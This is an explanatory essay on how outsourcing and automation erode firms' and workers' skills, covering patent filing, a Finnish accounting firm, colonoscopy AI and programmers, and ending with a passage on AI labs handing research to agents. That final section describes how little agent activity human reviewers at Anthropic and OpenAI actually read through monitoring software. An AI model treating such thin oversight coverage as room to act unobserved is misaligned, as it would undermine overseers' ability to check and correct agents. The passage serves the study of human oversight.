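To see why, suppose a supplier offers a computer that can adjust the fuel flow ten times as often as the old one. This is useful only if the sensors and fuel valve can keep up and the engine can tolerate the changes in temperature. Each supplier understands its own part, but the engine maker has to predict how the parts will behave together, and may have to ask for a better valve before the new computer is worth buying. Engineers who understood only hydromechanical controls couldn't do this. The engine maker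 would also have to repeat the work each time the electronics improved, while a part like the gearbox would require it much less often.

Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, turn this into a general rule. If technologies are stable and the interactions between parts are predictable, a firm can buy parts on the open market and assemble them. If technologies change quickly and interactions are unpredictable, the firm does best to keep nearly everything in-house or work very closely with a few suppliers. If technologies change quickly or interactions are unpredictable, but not both, the firm can outsource widely but needs to know about much more than it makes. They put cars in this group because the technology is fairly stable but engineers don't fully understand how the parts interact.

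The American engine maker GE later formed a joint venture with an existing partner to develop and produce control computers for newer engines, according to BAE Systems' *FADEC International marks 10 years of pioneering collaboration for engine controls*. This fits the view that these computers had become too important to leave entirely to a supplier, though firms also form joint ventures to share costs.

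### Paying for engineers who look redundant

To keep this knowledge, a firm must pay engineers to understand work it already pays a supplier to do. Neither Fine and Whitney nor Takeishi gives a figure for the cost, but an invented example shows why the spending is hard to defend.

Suppose a firm spends $2 million a year on a group of engineers who understand a part it buys. In most years the supplier delivers a good part without their help. Once every eight years the technology changes, and the group saves the firm $24 million in redesign costs. That is more than the $16 million the group costs over those eight years, so it's worth keeping. But a manager who disbands it just after one change will save $2 million a year and see no harm until the next change. By then the manager may have moved on, and the firm can't quickly rebuild the group if its members' knowledge took years to acquire.

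The same arithmetic shows that a firm shouldn't keep every such group. If the technology changed only once in 20 years, the group would cost 40 to save 24. The break-even point is one change every 12 years. Firms don't know these numbers in advance, so a manager can easily argue that any particular group isn't worth keeping. Takeishi's results suggest the example is realistic in one respect, since carmakers' knowledge was worth much more in projects with new technology than in ordinary ones.

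One anonymous carmaker in Takeishi's study scored higher than the others on both kinds of knowledge. It moved engineers between components so they would learn how the parts affected each other. Department heads objected to losing experienced people, and at other carmakers these objections often prevailed. This carmaker required the moves for promotion to manager, except for engineers who chose a separate specialist career. All eight of its engineers who answered a survey had previously designed a component related to their current one, compared with only half at one competitor.

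Each objection was probably reasonable, because moving a good engineer does slow the current project. So a firm that decides these cases one at a time can lose its knowledge through a series of sensible exceptions, much as it can through a series of sensible outsourcing decisions. The promotion rule made exceptions harder to grant.

An engineer who changes components too often never learns any of them well, so the carmaker limited most moves to a single division, such as chassis design. It also kept written design standards and reports, taught internal classes on particular components, and rewarded engineers mainly for advancing component technology. Another carmaker told Takeishi that its engineers "learn from suppliers" about a new component.

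These measures help engineers pass on what they know, but Takeishi admits that they don't fully explain how someone can understand a component without ever designing it. Possible ways that came up in the interviews were questioning suppliers closely, solving problems with them, and doing part of the same work in-house, which is the shadow engineering that Becker and Zirpoli also proposed.

Continuing to make some of its own parts may also have helped Toyota keep the engineers who understood them. It still made 30% of its transmissions, so it needed people who knew how to produce them, whatever it decided about the rest. Firms can also keep work in-house for less deliberate reasons. Fine and Whitney say General Motors kept making so many components because of its contract with the car workers' union.

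Knowledge also gives an integrator influence over its suppliers. Brusoni and Prencipe argue that suppliers accept an integrator's decisions when they believe it can solve problems they can't. They report that some integrators cut too many staff under short-term cost pressure and could no longer define the overall problem they wanted suppliers to help solve. Their suppliers then stopped assuming that these integrators knew what they were doing. A manager could cite this loss of influence as a reason not to cut staff, but would find it hard to estimate its cost.

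By July 1994, when money was tight, even Toyota was interested in outsourcing some kinds of factory equipment. That may have been sensible. Fine and Whitney acknowledge that Japanese companies sometimes built ordinary equipment themselves, and that Toyota may have been keeping work that suppliers could have done for less.

### Whether success paid for the knowledge

Toyota and the engine makers could afford to keep these engineers more easily than most firms could, and perhaps successful firms can afford to know more than they need. Prencipe reports that the three largest engine makers held about 90% of the world market for large turbofans, the engines that power airliners, so they could expect to still be in business when the next technology arrived. Hewlett-Packard, by contrast, decided a few years before the Kittyhawk that it could not afford to keep up with every technology in a disk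 drive.

Fine and Whitney observe that Toyota developed good cars quickly and controlled its costs well, but say they don't know whether its choices about what to make itself were the reason. Toyota also paid much closer attention than American firms to what Fine and Whitney call human and cultural factors.

Takeishi's comparison is more informative because the carmakers were all Japanese and used the same suppliers, yet knew different amounts about the parts they bought. According to Takeishi, the best-informed carmaker's measures required no special investment. They were difficult mainly because managers had to enforce them for years and engineers had to write things down when they were busy. But the analysis didn't account for each carmaker's profits or size, except partly through its share of the supplier's sales. A richer carmaker might have had better engineers and other advantages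 that improved its components. The study also measured component quality, so it can't show whether the knowledge paid for itself.

Brusoni and Prencipe retell a case from Chesbrough and Kusunoki's research on disk-drive makers that had all outsourced heavily. For a time, these firms could buy standard components and combine them. Then a new kind of read head, the magneto-resistive head, required them to design the parts of the drive together again. Fujitsu had bought components like its competitors, but had continued its own research on materials, components and the whole drive. It made the change more successfully than they did.

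This suggests the knowledge itself helped, since outsourcing alone doesn't distinguish Fujitsu from its competitors. But Fujitsu was a large electronics company that could pay for research its drive business didn't immediately need, and researchers picked the case after they knew the result. Takeishi's survey has a similar limitation because it covered only carmakers still launching new cars, so it would have missed any that kept their engineers but ran out of money before the next change in technology.

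## What studies of many firms find

Boeing's 787 became a famous case because it went wrong. Few people write about a firm that outsources its components and carries on as before. Suppose 100 firms outsource heavily, 98 gain 5 each, and two lose 100 each. Someone who reads only about the two failures will think heavy outsourcing is ruinous, without learning that the risk of such a loss was one in fifty. The average across all 100 firms is a gain of 2.9, which doesn't show that risk either.

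Studies of large samples show how firms that outsource fare on average. Most measure sales, profit or new products, which can rise or fall for many reasons. The few that measure an ability outsourcing might have weakened test the idea of hollowing out most directly.

### Abilities close to the outsourced work

*The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing* (Reitzig and Wagner, 2010) followed 504 European firms that applied for many patents between 1980 and 2001. A firm can file an application itself or pay outside patent lawyers to do it. Whoever files has to search for earlier inventions, and in doing so learns what competitors are working on.

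The firm needs that information for another task, challenging competitors' patents. It must file a challenge within nine months after the European Patent Office grants a patent, so it has to spot the patent quickly and know the earlier inventions well enough to contest it. An outside lawyer doesn't know the firm's technology strategy, and so may come across a rival's work without seeing why it matters.

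Reitzig and Wagner estimate that a firm that goes from filing all its own patent applications to outsourcing all of them challenges 27% fewer patents. A firm that used to challenge 11 a year would now challenge about 8. They compared each firm with itself in other years, so lasting differences between firms can't explain the drop. The patent office granted a larger share of the applications that outside lawyers filed, so a manager who judged the decision by the filing results would have seen only an improvement.

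Some of the loss seems to come from forgetting. A firm that works in two technologies and outsources half its patent filing can give up all the filing in one technology or keep half in each. Firms that kept a share of every technology challenged about 7% more patents than firms that split the work by technology. Fiat used the same principle when its engineers designed every important system for one car instead of two systems for every car. But the 7% gain makes up for only part of the 27% loss, and the result was less stable when Reitzig and Wagner looked only at older applications.

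The number of challenges is an imperfect measure of ability. A firm that closes its patent department may file fewer because it has fewer people to do the work or has lost interest in fighting. Reitzig and Wagner adjusted for how much of the litigation itself went to outside lawyers, but they accept that other differences between the firms may have affected the result. Their method also left out firms whose number of challenges never changed, most of which never challenged anyone. They reasonably treat these as firms that see no value in challenges, but a firm that had lost the ability before the study began would look the same.

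Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, asked a similar question about technologies that improve a firm's business processes. Outsourcing gives a firm access to such a technology, but the firm may still struggle to fit it into the way it works. According to Kotabe, Mol and colleagues in *Outsourcing and its implications for market success*, Weigelt found that firms that outsourced more of the technology were less able to integrate it and did worse in the market. One reason is that a firm learns what customers want by making repeated small changes, which may require renegotiating the contract when an outside supplier is involved.

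Weigelt and Sarkar (2012), in *Performance implications of outsourcing for technological innovations*, describe how outsourcing an emerging technology can make firms more efficient but less able to adapt.

### The inverted U

Several studies, including *The Limit to Outsourcing* by Murray, Kotabe and colleagues, find that outsourcing improves a firm's performance up to a point and worsens it beyond that. Rothaermel and Alexandre (2009) argue in *Ambidexterity in Technology Sourcing* that both extremes are risky, because a firm that develops all its own technology may become obsolete, while one that gets all of it from outside may lose the competence to profit from innovation.

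Kotabe and Mol (2009), in *Outsourcing and Financial Performance*, found the inverted-U curve in the financial results of Dutch manufacturers in 1995 and 1998. The curve was steeper for firms whose circumstances were hard to predict, so outsourcing too much or too little cost them more.

Kotabe and colleagues then studied market share using 19,451 yearly records of Dutch manufacturers from 1993 to 1998. The data come from the same country and period, so the confirmation is only partly independent. They measured outsourcing as a firm's industrial purchases divided by its sales, a ratio that averaged 47%. They then used their estimates to predict the market share of a firm that was average in every respect except outsourcing.

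| Purchases as a share of sales | Predicted market share | Prediction if the effect depends on sales per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.300% | 0.342% |
| 29% | 0.351% | 0.372% |
| 47% (average) | 0.382% | 0.382% |
| 66% | 0.388% | 0.369% |
| 84% | 0.368% | 0.335% |

In the middle column, the heaviest outsourcers have about 5% less market share than firms at the peak, and the lightest have about 23% less, so outsourcing too little looks much worse than outsourcing too much. In the right-hand column, the two look about equally bad, and the peak moves from roughly 60% to just below the average. The typical firm should therefore outsource more according to the middle column, but slightly less according to the right-hand one.

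It is hard to say which version to believe. Sales per employee is meant to measure a firm's productivity, but outsourcing raises it automatically, because a firm that outsources its assembly keeps its sales and has fewer employees. Kotabe and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Their measure of outsourcing also includes things the firm never made. A manufacturer that has always bought its steel counts as outsourcing it, and its measured outsourcing rises if steel prices rise faster than the manufacturer's own prices. The data can't show whether a firm gave up work it used to do, which is the only way it could lose an ability through outsourcing.

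Even a perfectly measured curve wouldn't prove that firms lose knowledge. Suppose a firm has ten tasks, and suppliers do five of them better than the firm and five worse. Outsourcing each of the first five increases the firm's gain by 10, and outsourcing each of the others reduces it by 10. A sensible firm starts with the tasks suppliers do better, so its gain rises to 50 after five tasks and falls back to zero after ten. The earlier ten-task example had the same peak and final result, but in this one the firm loses no knowledge.

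In a 2006 study described by Kotabe and colleagues, Rothaermel, Hitt and Jobe found an inverted U and explained it partly in this way. They also pointed out that each additional supplier takes up managers' time and adds administrative costs.

The same reasoning explains why studies of a single activity disagree. Kotabe and colleagues say that finding a curve in such a study is essentially "luck of the draw". The curve appears only when the sample includes both tasks that suit outsourcing and tasks that don't. If all the tasks suit it, more outsourcing always seems to help, and if none do, more always seems to hurt.

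The relationship between outsourcing and performance may take different shapes for different products. Kambara (2016), in *Outsourcing and performance in Japanese manufacturing firms*, used data on 254 makers of electronic devices to argue that it can be either an inverted U or an ordinary U, in which firms that outsource a moderate amount do worst, depending on the product's architecture. Fine and Whitney made a related point when they contrasted the home stereo with the aeroplane.

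### How far to trust the peak

Grimpe and Kaiser (2010), in *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition*, studied research outsourcing by German firms. They used 4,564 survey responses from 3,966 firms, collected in 2001, 2005 and 2009, and measured success by the share of sales that came from products new to the market. About a third of the responses came from firms that paid contractors to do research, and these firms spent an average of 2% of their sales on it. They earned 10.6% of their sales from products new to the market, compared with 7.5% for the other firms.

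After adjusting for size, industry and other differences between firms, Grimpe and Kaiser fitted a parabola to the results. Its height is *bx* − *cx*², where *x* is spending on outside research as a share of sales, *b* is the benefit of the first bit of spending, and *c* sets how quickly that benefit shrinks as spending rises. The parabola peaks at *b*/2*c*. In one version, *b* is 0.985 and *c* is 0.567 for a firm with no research of its own, so the peak is at 0.87, which taken literally means that such a firm should spend 87% of its sales on outside research.

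Almost no firm comes near that level. Of the firms that outsourced research, 90% spent no more than about 4% of their sales on it, and 99% spent no more than about 38%. Only about 15 of the 1,511 responses from outsourcing firms were above 38%, and some of those may come from young companies with hardly any sales yet. Even at 38%, the estimated benefit of spending slightly more is still over half of what it was at the start. Grimpe and Kaiser say that firms rarely reach the peak.

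The peak's position also depends on the equation. The simplest version puts it at 116% of sales, and a version that accounts for research partners puts it at about 65% for a firm with none.

A parabola can show a decline that isn't in the data. Suppose outsourcing one task raises a firm's profit by 10, outsourcing two raises it by 16, and no firm in the sample has outsourced more than two. The parabola that fits these figures is 12*x* − 2*x*², which peaks at three tasks and falls to zero at six. But a gain that levels off at 20 and never falls would fit them equally well. The figures show only that the second task helped less than the first.

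The German study is therefore good evidence that outsourcing research has diminishing returns, but only weak evidence that firms outsource too much of it. The Dutch evidence is stronger evidence of too much outsourcing, because market share is estimated to peak at a level of outsourcing well within the range observed among firms.

### Research, partners and preparation

Grimpe and Kaiser also found that firms get more from outsourced research when they do research of their own, as Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity would predict. They call the effect economically important, but it appears small for most firms in their data. The average firm that outsourced research spent 8% of its sales on its own research. They estimate that this raised the initial benefit of outsourced research by only about 1% compared with a firm that did none of its own. Among the 1% of firms that spent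 the most on their own research, the increase was about 10%.

Research partnerships made more difference. Firms could name up to six types of partner, such as customers, suppliers and universities, and each type raised the initial benefit of outsourced research by about 15%. In a partnership the firm's own staff do part of the work, so they may learn more than from a contractor's finished report. But firms that are good at research may also attract partners more easily.

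Handley (2012) argues that firms seeking aggressive savings often let go of the people and equipment that did the outsourced work, and can lose a significant operational capability as a result. Handley's earlier research used data from 198 executives and managers responsible for outsourcing. It found that projects did better when the firm had evaluated the decision thoroughly and then actively managed its relationship with the supplier. More complete contracts did not distinguish successful projects from failed ones.

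Both tasks require people who understand the work, so a firm may manage its first outsourcing decisions well and later ones badly. A survey of separate projects can't show whether this happens.

### Why the averages may mislead

A firm in trouble may outsource to cut costs. If its results then get worse, outsourcing may look like the cause of problems that began earlier. Outsourcing may also look like the cause of a firm's success when the success came first and gave the firm more money to spend on outside research. The German firms that outsourced research were about twice the size of the others.

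Comparing each firm with itself over time removes lasting differences of this kind. Reitzig and Wagner did this in their main analysis, and Kotabe and colleagues did it as a check and still found the curve. But the method can't separate the effect of outsourcing from that of a crisis that makes a firm outsource and lose customers in the same year.

Ratios can also mislead, because falling sales can make a failing firm look like a heavy outsourcer. Suppose a firm spends $2 million a year on outside research and its sales fall from $100 million to $20 million. Its measured outsourcing rises from 2% to 10% of sales, although it has outsourced nothing new.

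Some studies rely on managers' reports about their own firms. A manager who chose a supplier has a reason to say the project went well, and a firm that has lost its abilities may have nobody left who would notice. The patent records and the Dutch figures avoid these problems.

Firms that fail completely tend to disappear from samples. Grimpe and Kaiser included only firms that had recently introduced a new product, so their main analysis leaves out any firm that had become unable to develop one. They tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each firm was to innovate. Their results barely changed, but they based those estimates on the same characteristics they used in their main analysis, so the correction depends heavily on their assumptions about the shape of the equations.

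Many of the studies are also too short to detect delayed harm. The average firm in the German sample appears 1.2 times, so Grimpe and Kaiser were mostly comparing different firms, not following the same firm as it outsourced more. The Dutch records cover six years, and in the earlier example of delayed harm, outsourcing still looked like a success in the sixth year. A six-year study of such firms would find that more outsourcing always helped, even though none of them would gain anything in the end.

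### How common the harm is

The average results don't support the claim that outsourcing usually hollows firms out. Most firms in these samples outsourced less than the estimated harmful amount, or were so close to the peak that the difference hardly mattered. The patent study supports a narrower claim, that outsourcing one task can weaken a firm's ability to do a related one. In the ten-task example, this loss accelerated as outsourcing increased, but Reitzig and Wagner found no sign of that acceleration.

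Other results conflict with the claim more directly. *Onshore and offshore outsourcing of technology development and firm performance*, a conference paper, found that outsourcing technology development abroad improved firms' financial performance because the foreign technology forced them to learn. Outsourcing it at home did not necessarily help. McEvily and Marcus, whose 2005 study Kotabe and colleagues cite, found that firms gained abilities by solving problems jointly with their suppliers.

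By contrast, according to Kotabe and colleagues, Leachman, Pegels and Shin found that manufacturing performance fell faster and faster as firms' outsourcing rose from 30% to 80%, with no beneficial range. A review of two decades of research on outsourced information technology found positive effects in some cases, negative effects in others, and no effect in others.

One reason for the disagreement may be that researchers have mostly measured something other than the loss of abilities. Bustinza, Arias-Aranda and Gutierrez-Gutierrez, who studied service firms, argue that research has undervalued the effect of outsourcing on firms' competitive capabilities. A figure for total purchases combines steel with engine designs, although only the designs are likely to involve knowledge that the firm will miss.

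Large samples also rarely show whether a firm lost its abilities one step at a time. In a 2008 paper, Kotabe, Mol and Ketkar looked for such a sequence by following Emerson Radio, Philips and Sony over a long period. Competition pushed each company to cut costs by outsourcing more, and each eventually realised that relying on suppliers had weakened its technology. This is closer to hollowing out than anything in the large samples, but three companies can't show how often it happens.

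Some of the same researchers interviewed 34 people in the Brazilian car industry in 2001, at factories where suppliers delivered complete modules to the assembly line. One interviewee said the company feared that "we may have gone too far in transferring the responsibilities to suppliers" and didn't know how to move back. When a fault appeared, the company now needed time to work out where it had come from.

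## An accounting team that relied on software and then lost it

A firm can also lose an ability by handing work to software instead of a supplier. An accounting firm in Finland used a program for years, removed it, and found that its accountants could no longer do the program's work. Researchers call this skill erosion, the decline of people's ability to do or check a task that a machine now does for them.

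The researchers found the case by accident. In November 2016 they began asking the firm's accountants what they thought of automation in general, and three mentioned that they were struggling with work a discontinued program used to do. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gave a first account. The researchers continued interviewing until 2020, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews with 16 people at the firm, the software's maker and a national accounting association.

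Few firms would admit to such a problem, so the interviews are valuable. But only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves. They were describing events from memory, and nobody had tested their skills before the firm bought the program. The firm used the program for more than a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years, from 2008 to 2015, according to the 2023 paper.

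### What the program did

The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept accounts for other companies. Its work included fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machines and equipment lose value. This is hard in Finland because a company may write off an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax. If a machine costs 100 and the company writes off 10 a year in its accounts and 20 a year for tax, after three years the machine is worth 70 in the accounts and 40 in the tax records. An accountant has to record the difference of 30 and keep it up to date. If nobody does this for many assets over several years, the error becomes very hard to trace.

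The program calculated both sets of figures and produced a report that looked exactly like the tax office's form. It came with answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and its maker updated it whenever the law changed. One experienced accountant said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

Both the software's maker and the firm had taken precautions. The program could show how it had reached each figure, and its maker offered training. The firm made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. But the others didn't have to attend outside courses, and they rarely looked at the program's explanations. One accountant often stopped listening during internal training, expecting the program to handle any change in the law. When the tax office asked a question, another pasted in the program's answer without thinking much about it.

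### What happened when the firm removed it

In 2015 senior managers replaced several accounting systems with a single one to standardise the firm's work. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. The managers didn't realise how much the old program did, and they believed that accountants should know how to do that work themselves.

The accountants had asked for certain features before the change, but they couldn't list everything the old program did. Like Fiat's engineers, they had trouble specifying work they no longer did. Someone described the function that recorded the differences between accounting and tax values as a "luxury feature", and the firm left it out. The accountant responsible for the team's expertise disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

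Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences, and some of the accountants hadn't known that anyone needed to. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's maker, who reconstructed the missing figures and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

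This is strong evidence of a lost ability, because the firm took the work back and its staff couldn't do it. But some of them had never had the ability. Of the two accountants who did most of the fixed-asset work, one had done it by hand before the firm bought the program and had forgotten how. The other had never done it by hand, and relying on the program had kept her from learning.

### How the team recovered

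The accountants studied the law and the old program's manual. They could still open old client records in the program, so they copied its reports into spreadsheets and worked backwards to see how it had calculated each figure. They solved difficult cases together and wrote instructions for future staff. The firm held workshops and made outside courses compulsory.

By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The team's manager described the period as "excruciating". One accountant who used to do mainly ordinary bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

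The firm had advantages that many others would lack. Its old records showed correct answers, the rules were written down, and the program's maker still employed people who understood the work. The firm later automated some of the repetitive steps again, but tried to make sure the whole team kept the knowledge.

### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a feedback loop. The accountants relied on the program because the work was difficult. It never seemed to make mistakes, so they became complacent. They stopped keeping track of what the program was doing, updating their own knowledge, and checking the reports they sent to the tax office. Their skills declined as a result, which made the work even harder to do by hand and gave them more reason to rely on the program.

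A similar loop affected the whole firm. The program saved time, so the firm could do more work with the same staff. Its managers saw the benefit and no harm, so they had little reason to insist on training. The accountants then had even less reason to keep their skills up.

The loss stayed hidden because the program produced correct reports whether or not the accountants understood them, so managers who judged the team by its reports would have seen no decline. The accountants could discover the loss only by trying to do the work without the program, which they had no need to do. A less reliable program might have preserved more of their skill, because they would have had to correct its mistakes.

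Practising accountants who reviewed this explanation found that it made sense and was useful in their work. Their review gives it some support, but the explanation still comes from one firm. A better test would follow several firms using the same program, only some of which required regular practice.

### Whether the program was worth having

The team's manager still thought automation was "the way to go". Profit margins in accounting services were so thin that accounting for fixed assets by hand used up nearly all of them. But the manager also saw some good in the "return to the roots", because the accountants could now tell whether a figure made sense.

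Both of the manager's views could be right, though the papers don't compare the time the program saved with the time the team spent relearning. Suppose the program saved 500 hours a year for seven years, or 3,500 hours in total, and relearning the work took 1,500. The firm would still be 2,000 hours ahead. If the accountants had also spent 50 hours a year, or 350 hours in total, accounting for a few clients' assets by hand, and this had cut the relearning to 500 hours, the firm would have been 2,650 hours ahead.

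If the firm had never removed the program, though, the practice would have cost 50 hours a year and brought no visible return.

The firm also depended on the program's maker for knowledge, which gave the maker bargaining power. If the maker had raised its price, the firm would have struggled to leave.

### Doctors who used AI to find growths

The accounting program applied rules that its makers had written. AI systems that learn from data can now help with less predictable work, and some of the best evidence on how they affect skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, during this procedure, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video.

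In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The study covered only procedures done without AI, in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later procedures.

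The fall may have other causes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists critics' published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had lost skill.

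A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The figures for the six experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

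Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The AI also didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

The trial also can't rule out a real decline, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after giving up the AI.

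Other studies of colonoscopy are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues, whom the Norwegian researchers cite, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with AI improved doctors' later work, although it covered only six doctors.

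### Programmers who learned with AI

A randomised trial of programmers offers a closer parallel to the accountant who had never done the work by hand. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

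The AI group scored 50% on average and the group without AI 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, but the AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

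The results varied a great deal with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns.

| How they used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or fix faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |
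| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with. Some of the groups are also tiny.

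The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. Newer AI agents need less input from the user than this assistant did, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further.

People sometimes keep part of what AI helped them achieve. Customer-support staff kept some of their productivity gains when their AI system went down, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). In a randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants who had used AI did no worse once they lost it, and the less educated ones did slightly better than those who had never had it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested giving users feedback on how they were using AI. When these users later worked without AI, they did about as well as people who had never used it.

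### Doing a task and judging it

Someone who can no longer do a task may still be able to judge the result. A person who has forgotten long division can check an answer by multiplying. The accounting firm's clients could see that their balance sheets didn't match, even though they didn't know how to correct them. But other errors are harder to see. To tell whether a company has chosen a lawful way of writing off a power station, an accountant needs much of the knowledge required to choose one.

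How easily a doctor can correct the AI also depends on the kind of mistake. If the AI marks a harmless fold in the bowel, the doctor can look at the spot and dismiss it, but if it misses an adenoma, the doctor has to find the growth unaided. The unaided detection rates in Poland and Norway therefore measure the skill doctors need to catch what the AI misses.

Shen and Tamkin's quiz mostly tested judgement. They asked about finding faults, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise AI-written code, and they left out questions about writing code. Their trial suggests that people who let AI do the work while they are learning may be worse at checking AI's work later, but it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose judgement they already have.

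Losing judgement can cancel out the benefit of better software. Suppose a program gets 10 reports in 1,000 wrong and an accountant catches nine of them, so one wrong report reaches a client. A newer program gets two wrong, but the accountant can no longer recognise an error, so both reach clients, twice as many as before. If the newer program made fewer than one error in 1,000, though, clients would be better off even if nobody checked.

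Researchers can test the two abilities separately. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) recommends taking the AI away to see how well people do the task, and planting errors in its output to see how well they check it. People may do badly on either test because they aren't trying. In a reading experiment described in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost their AI assistant solved 76% of the problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had one. They also skipped more problems, so some of the difference may be due to lower effort.

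*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that no one has yet measured how people's ability to detect errors changes over the long run. Measuring it would take a lot of work, because even a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 correct ones is too imprecise to detect a moderate decline.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise AI agents lose the skills they need to do it, and that employers should set up procedures to preserve those skills. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer patients describe becoming slower at planning without AI and worse at checking its plans. To stay in practice, one doctor already makes at least one plan a week without AI, though the interviews can't show whether that is enough.

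## AI companies handing research work to AI agents

Some people who build AI no longer practise the work they supervise. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how its research had changed by May 2026, quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now writes most of the company's code.

Anthropic and OpenAI are using AI agents for more and more of the work of developing new models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) calls this transfer the handoff and divides it into work, review and decisions. Agents write code and run experiments, and they increasingly check one another's output. In a complete handoff, they would also choose what to research and approve major steps such as releasing a model.

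Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that has tested monitoring software at both companies. They want governments to make AI companies report how far the handoff has gone, so they have a reason to stress its speed. Most of their evidence comes from the companies, which decide what to measure and what to publish.

### What the companies measure

The best-known figure is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, which was in the low single digits before February 2025, above 80% by May 2026 and above 90% by November. Anthropic counts the lines that staff merge into its codebase and that its software can trace to Claude. Other automatic tools write some of the rest. A line counts the same whether an engineer specified it closely or barely looked at it, so the figure doesn't show how much of the code anyone at Anthropic understands.

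A second figure concerns research work that Claude "leads". The term comes from a six-level scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "AI collaborates" level, agents do large parts of a task while people direct them closely, make the decisions and combine the results. At the next level, "AI leads", agents complete most of the task from a broad request, while people supervise, redirect the agents when needed and approve the result.

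Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular reporting on AI's role in the company's research and development. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of this work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The share Claude led had risen quickly, from under 1% in February according to Pistillo and colleagues, or from 1% in March according to Reuters (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

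In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions, including safety assessments, but the definition of "led" doesn't support this. Someone who sets an agent's goal and approves its result still makes the main decision, though the agent makes many smaller ones along the way. The agent "led" in much the same sense as a supplier that designed a whole dashboard for Fiat. Later in the paper, Pistillo and colleagues describe decisions as the least advanced part of the handoff.

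The third figure is how much of the agents' activity people read. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, each a record of what an agent did. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people then read about 50. The software flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total must be 50 to 100 million, and people read about one in every one to two million. At OpenAI, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding agents' sessions went to a person for review.

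These figures cover only dedicated safety review, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform. They leave out engineers who look at the work they gave an agent.

A tiny share isn't necessarily alarming, either. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 4,000 years to read everything the agents wrote, but nobody had to read it all because a computer could check the proof. Most AI research has no such check, so someone has to judge whether an experiment was well designed.

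### Which tasks agents finish alone

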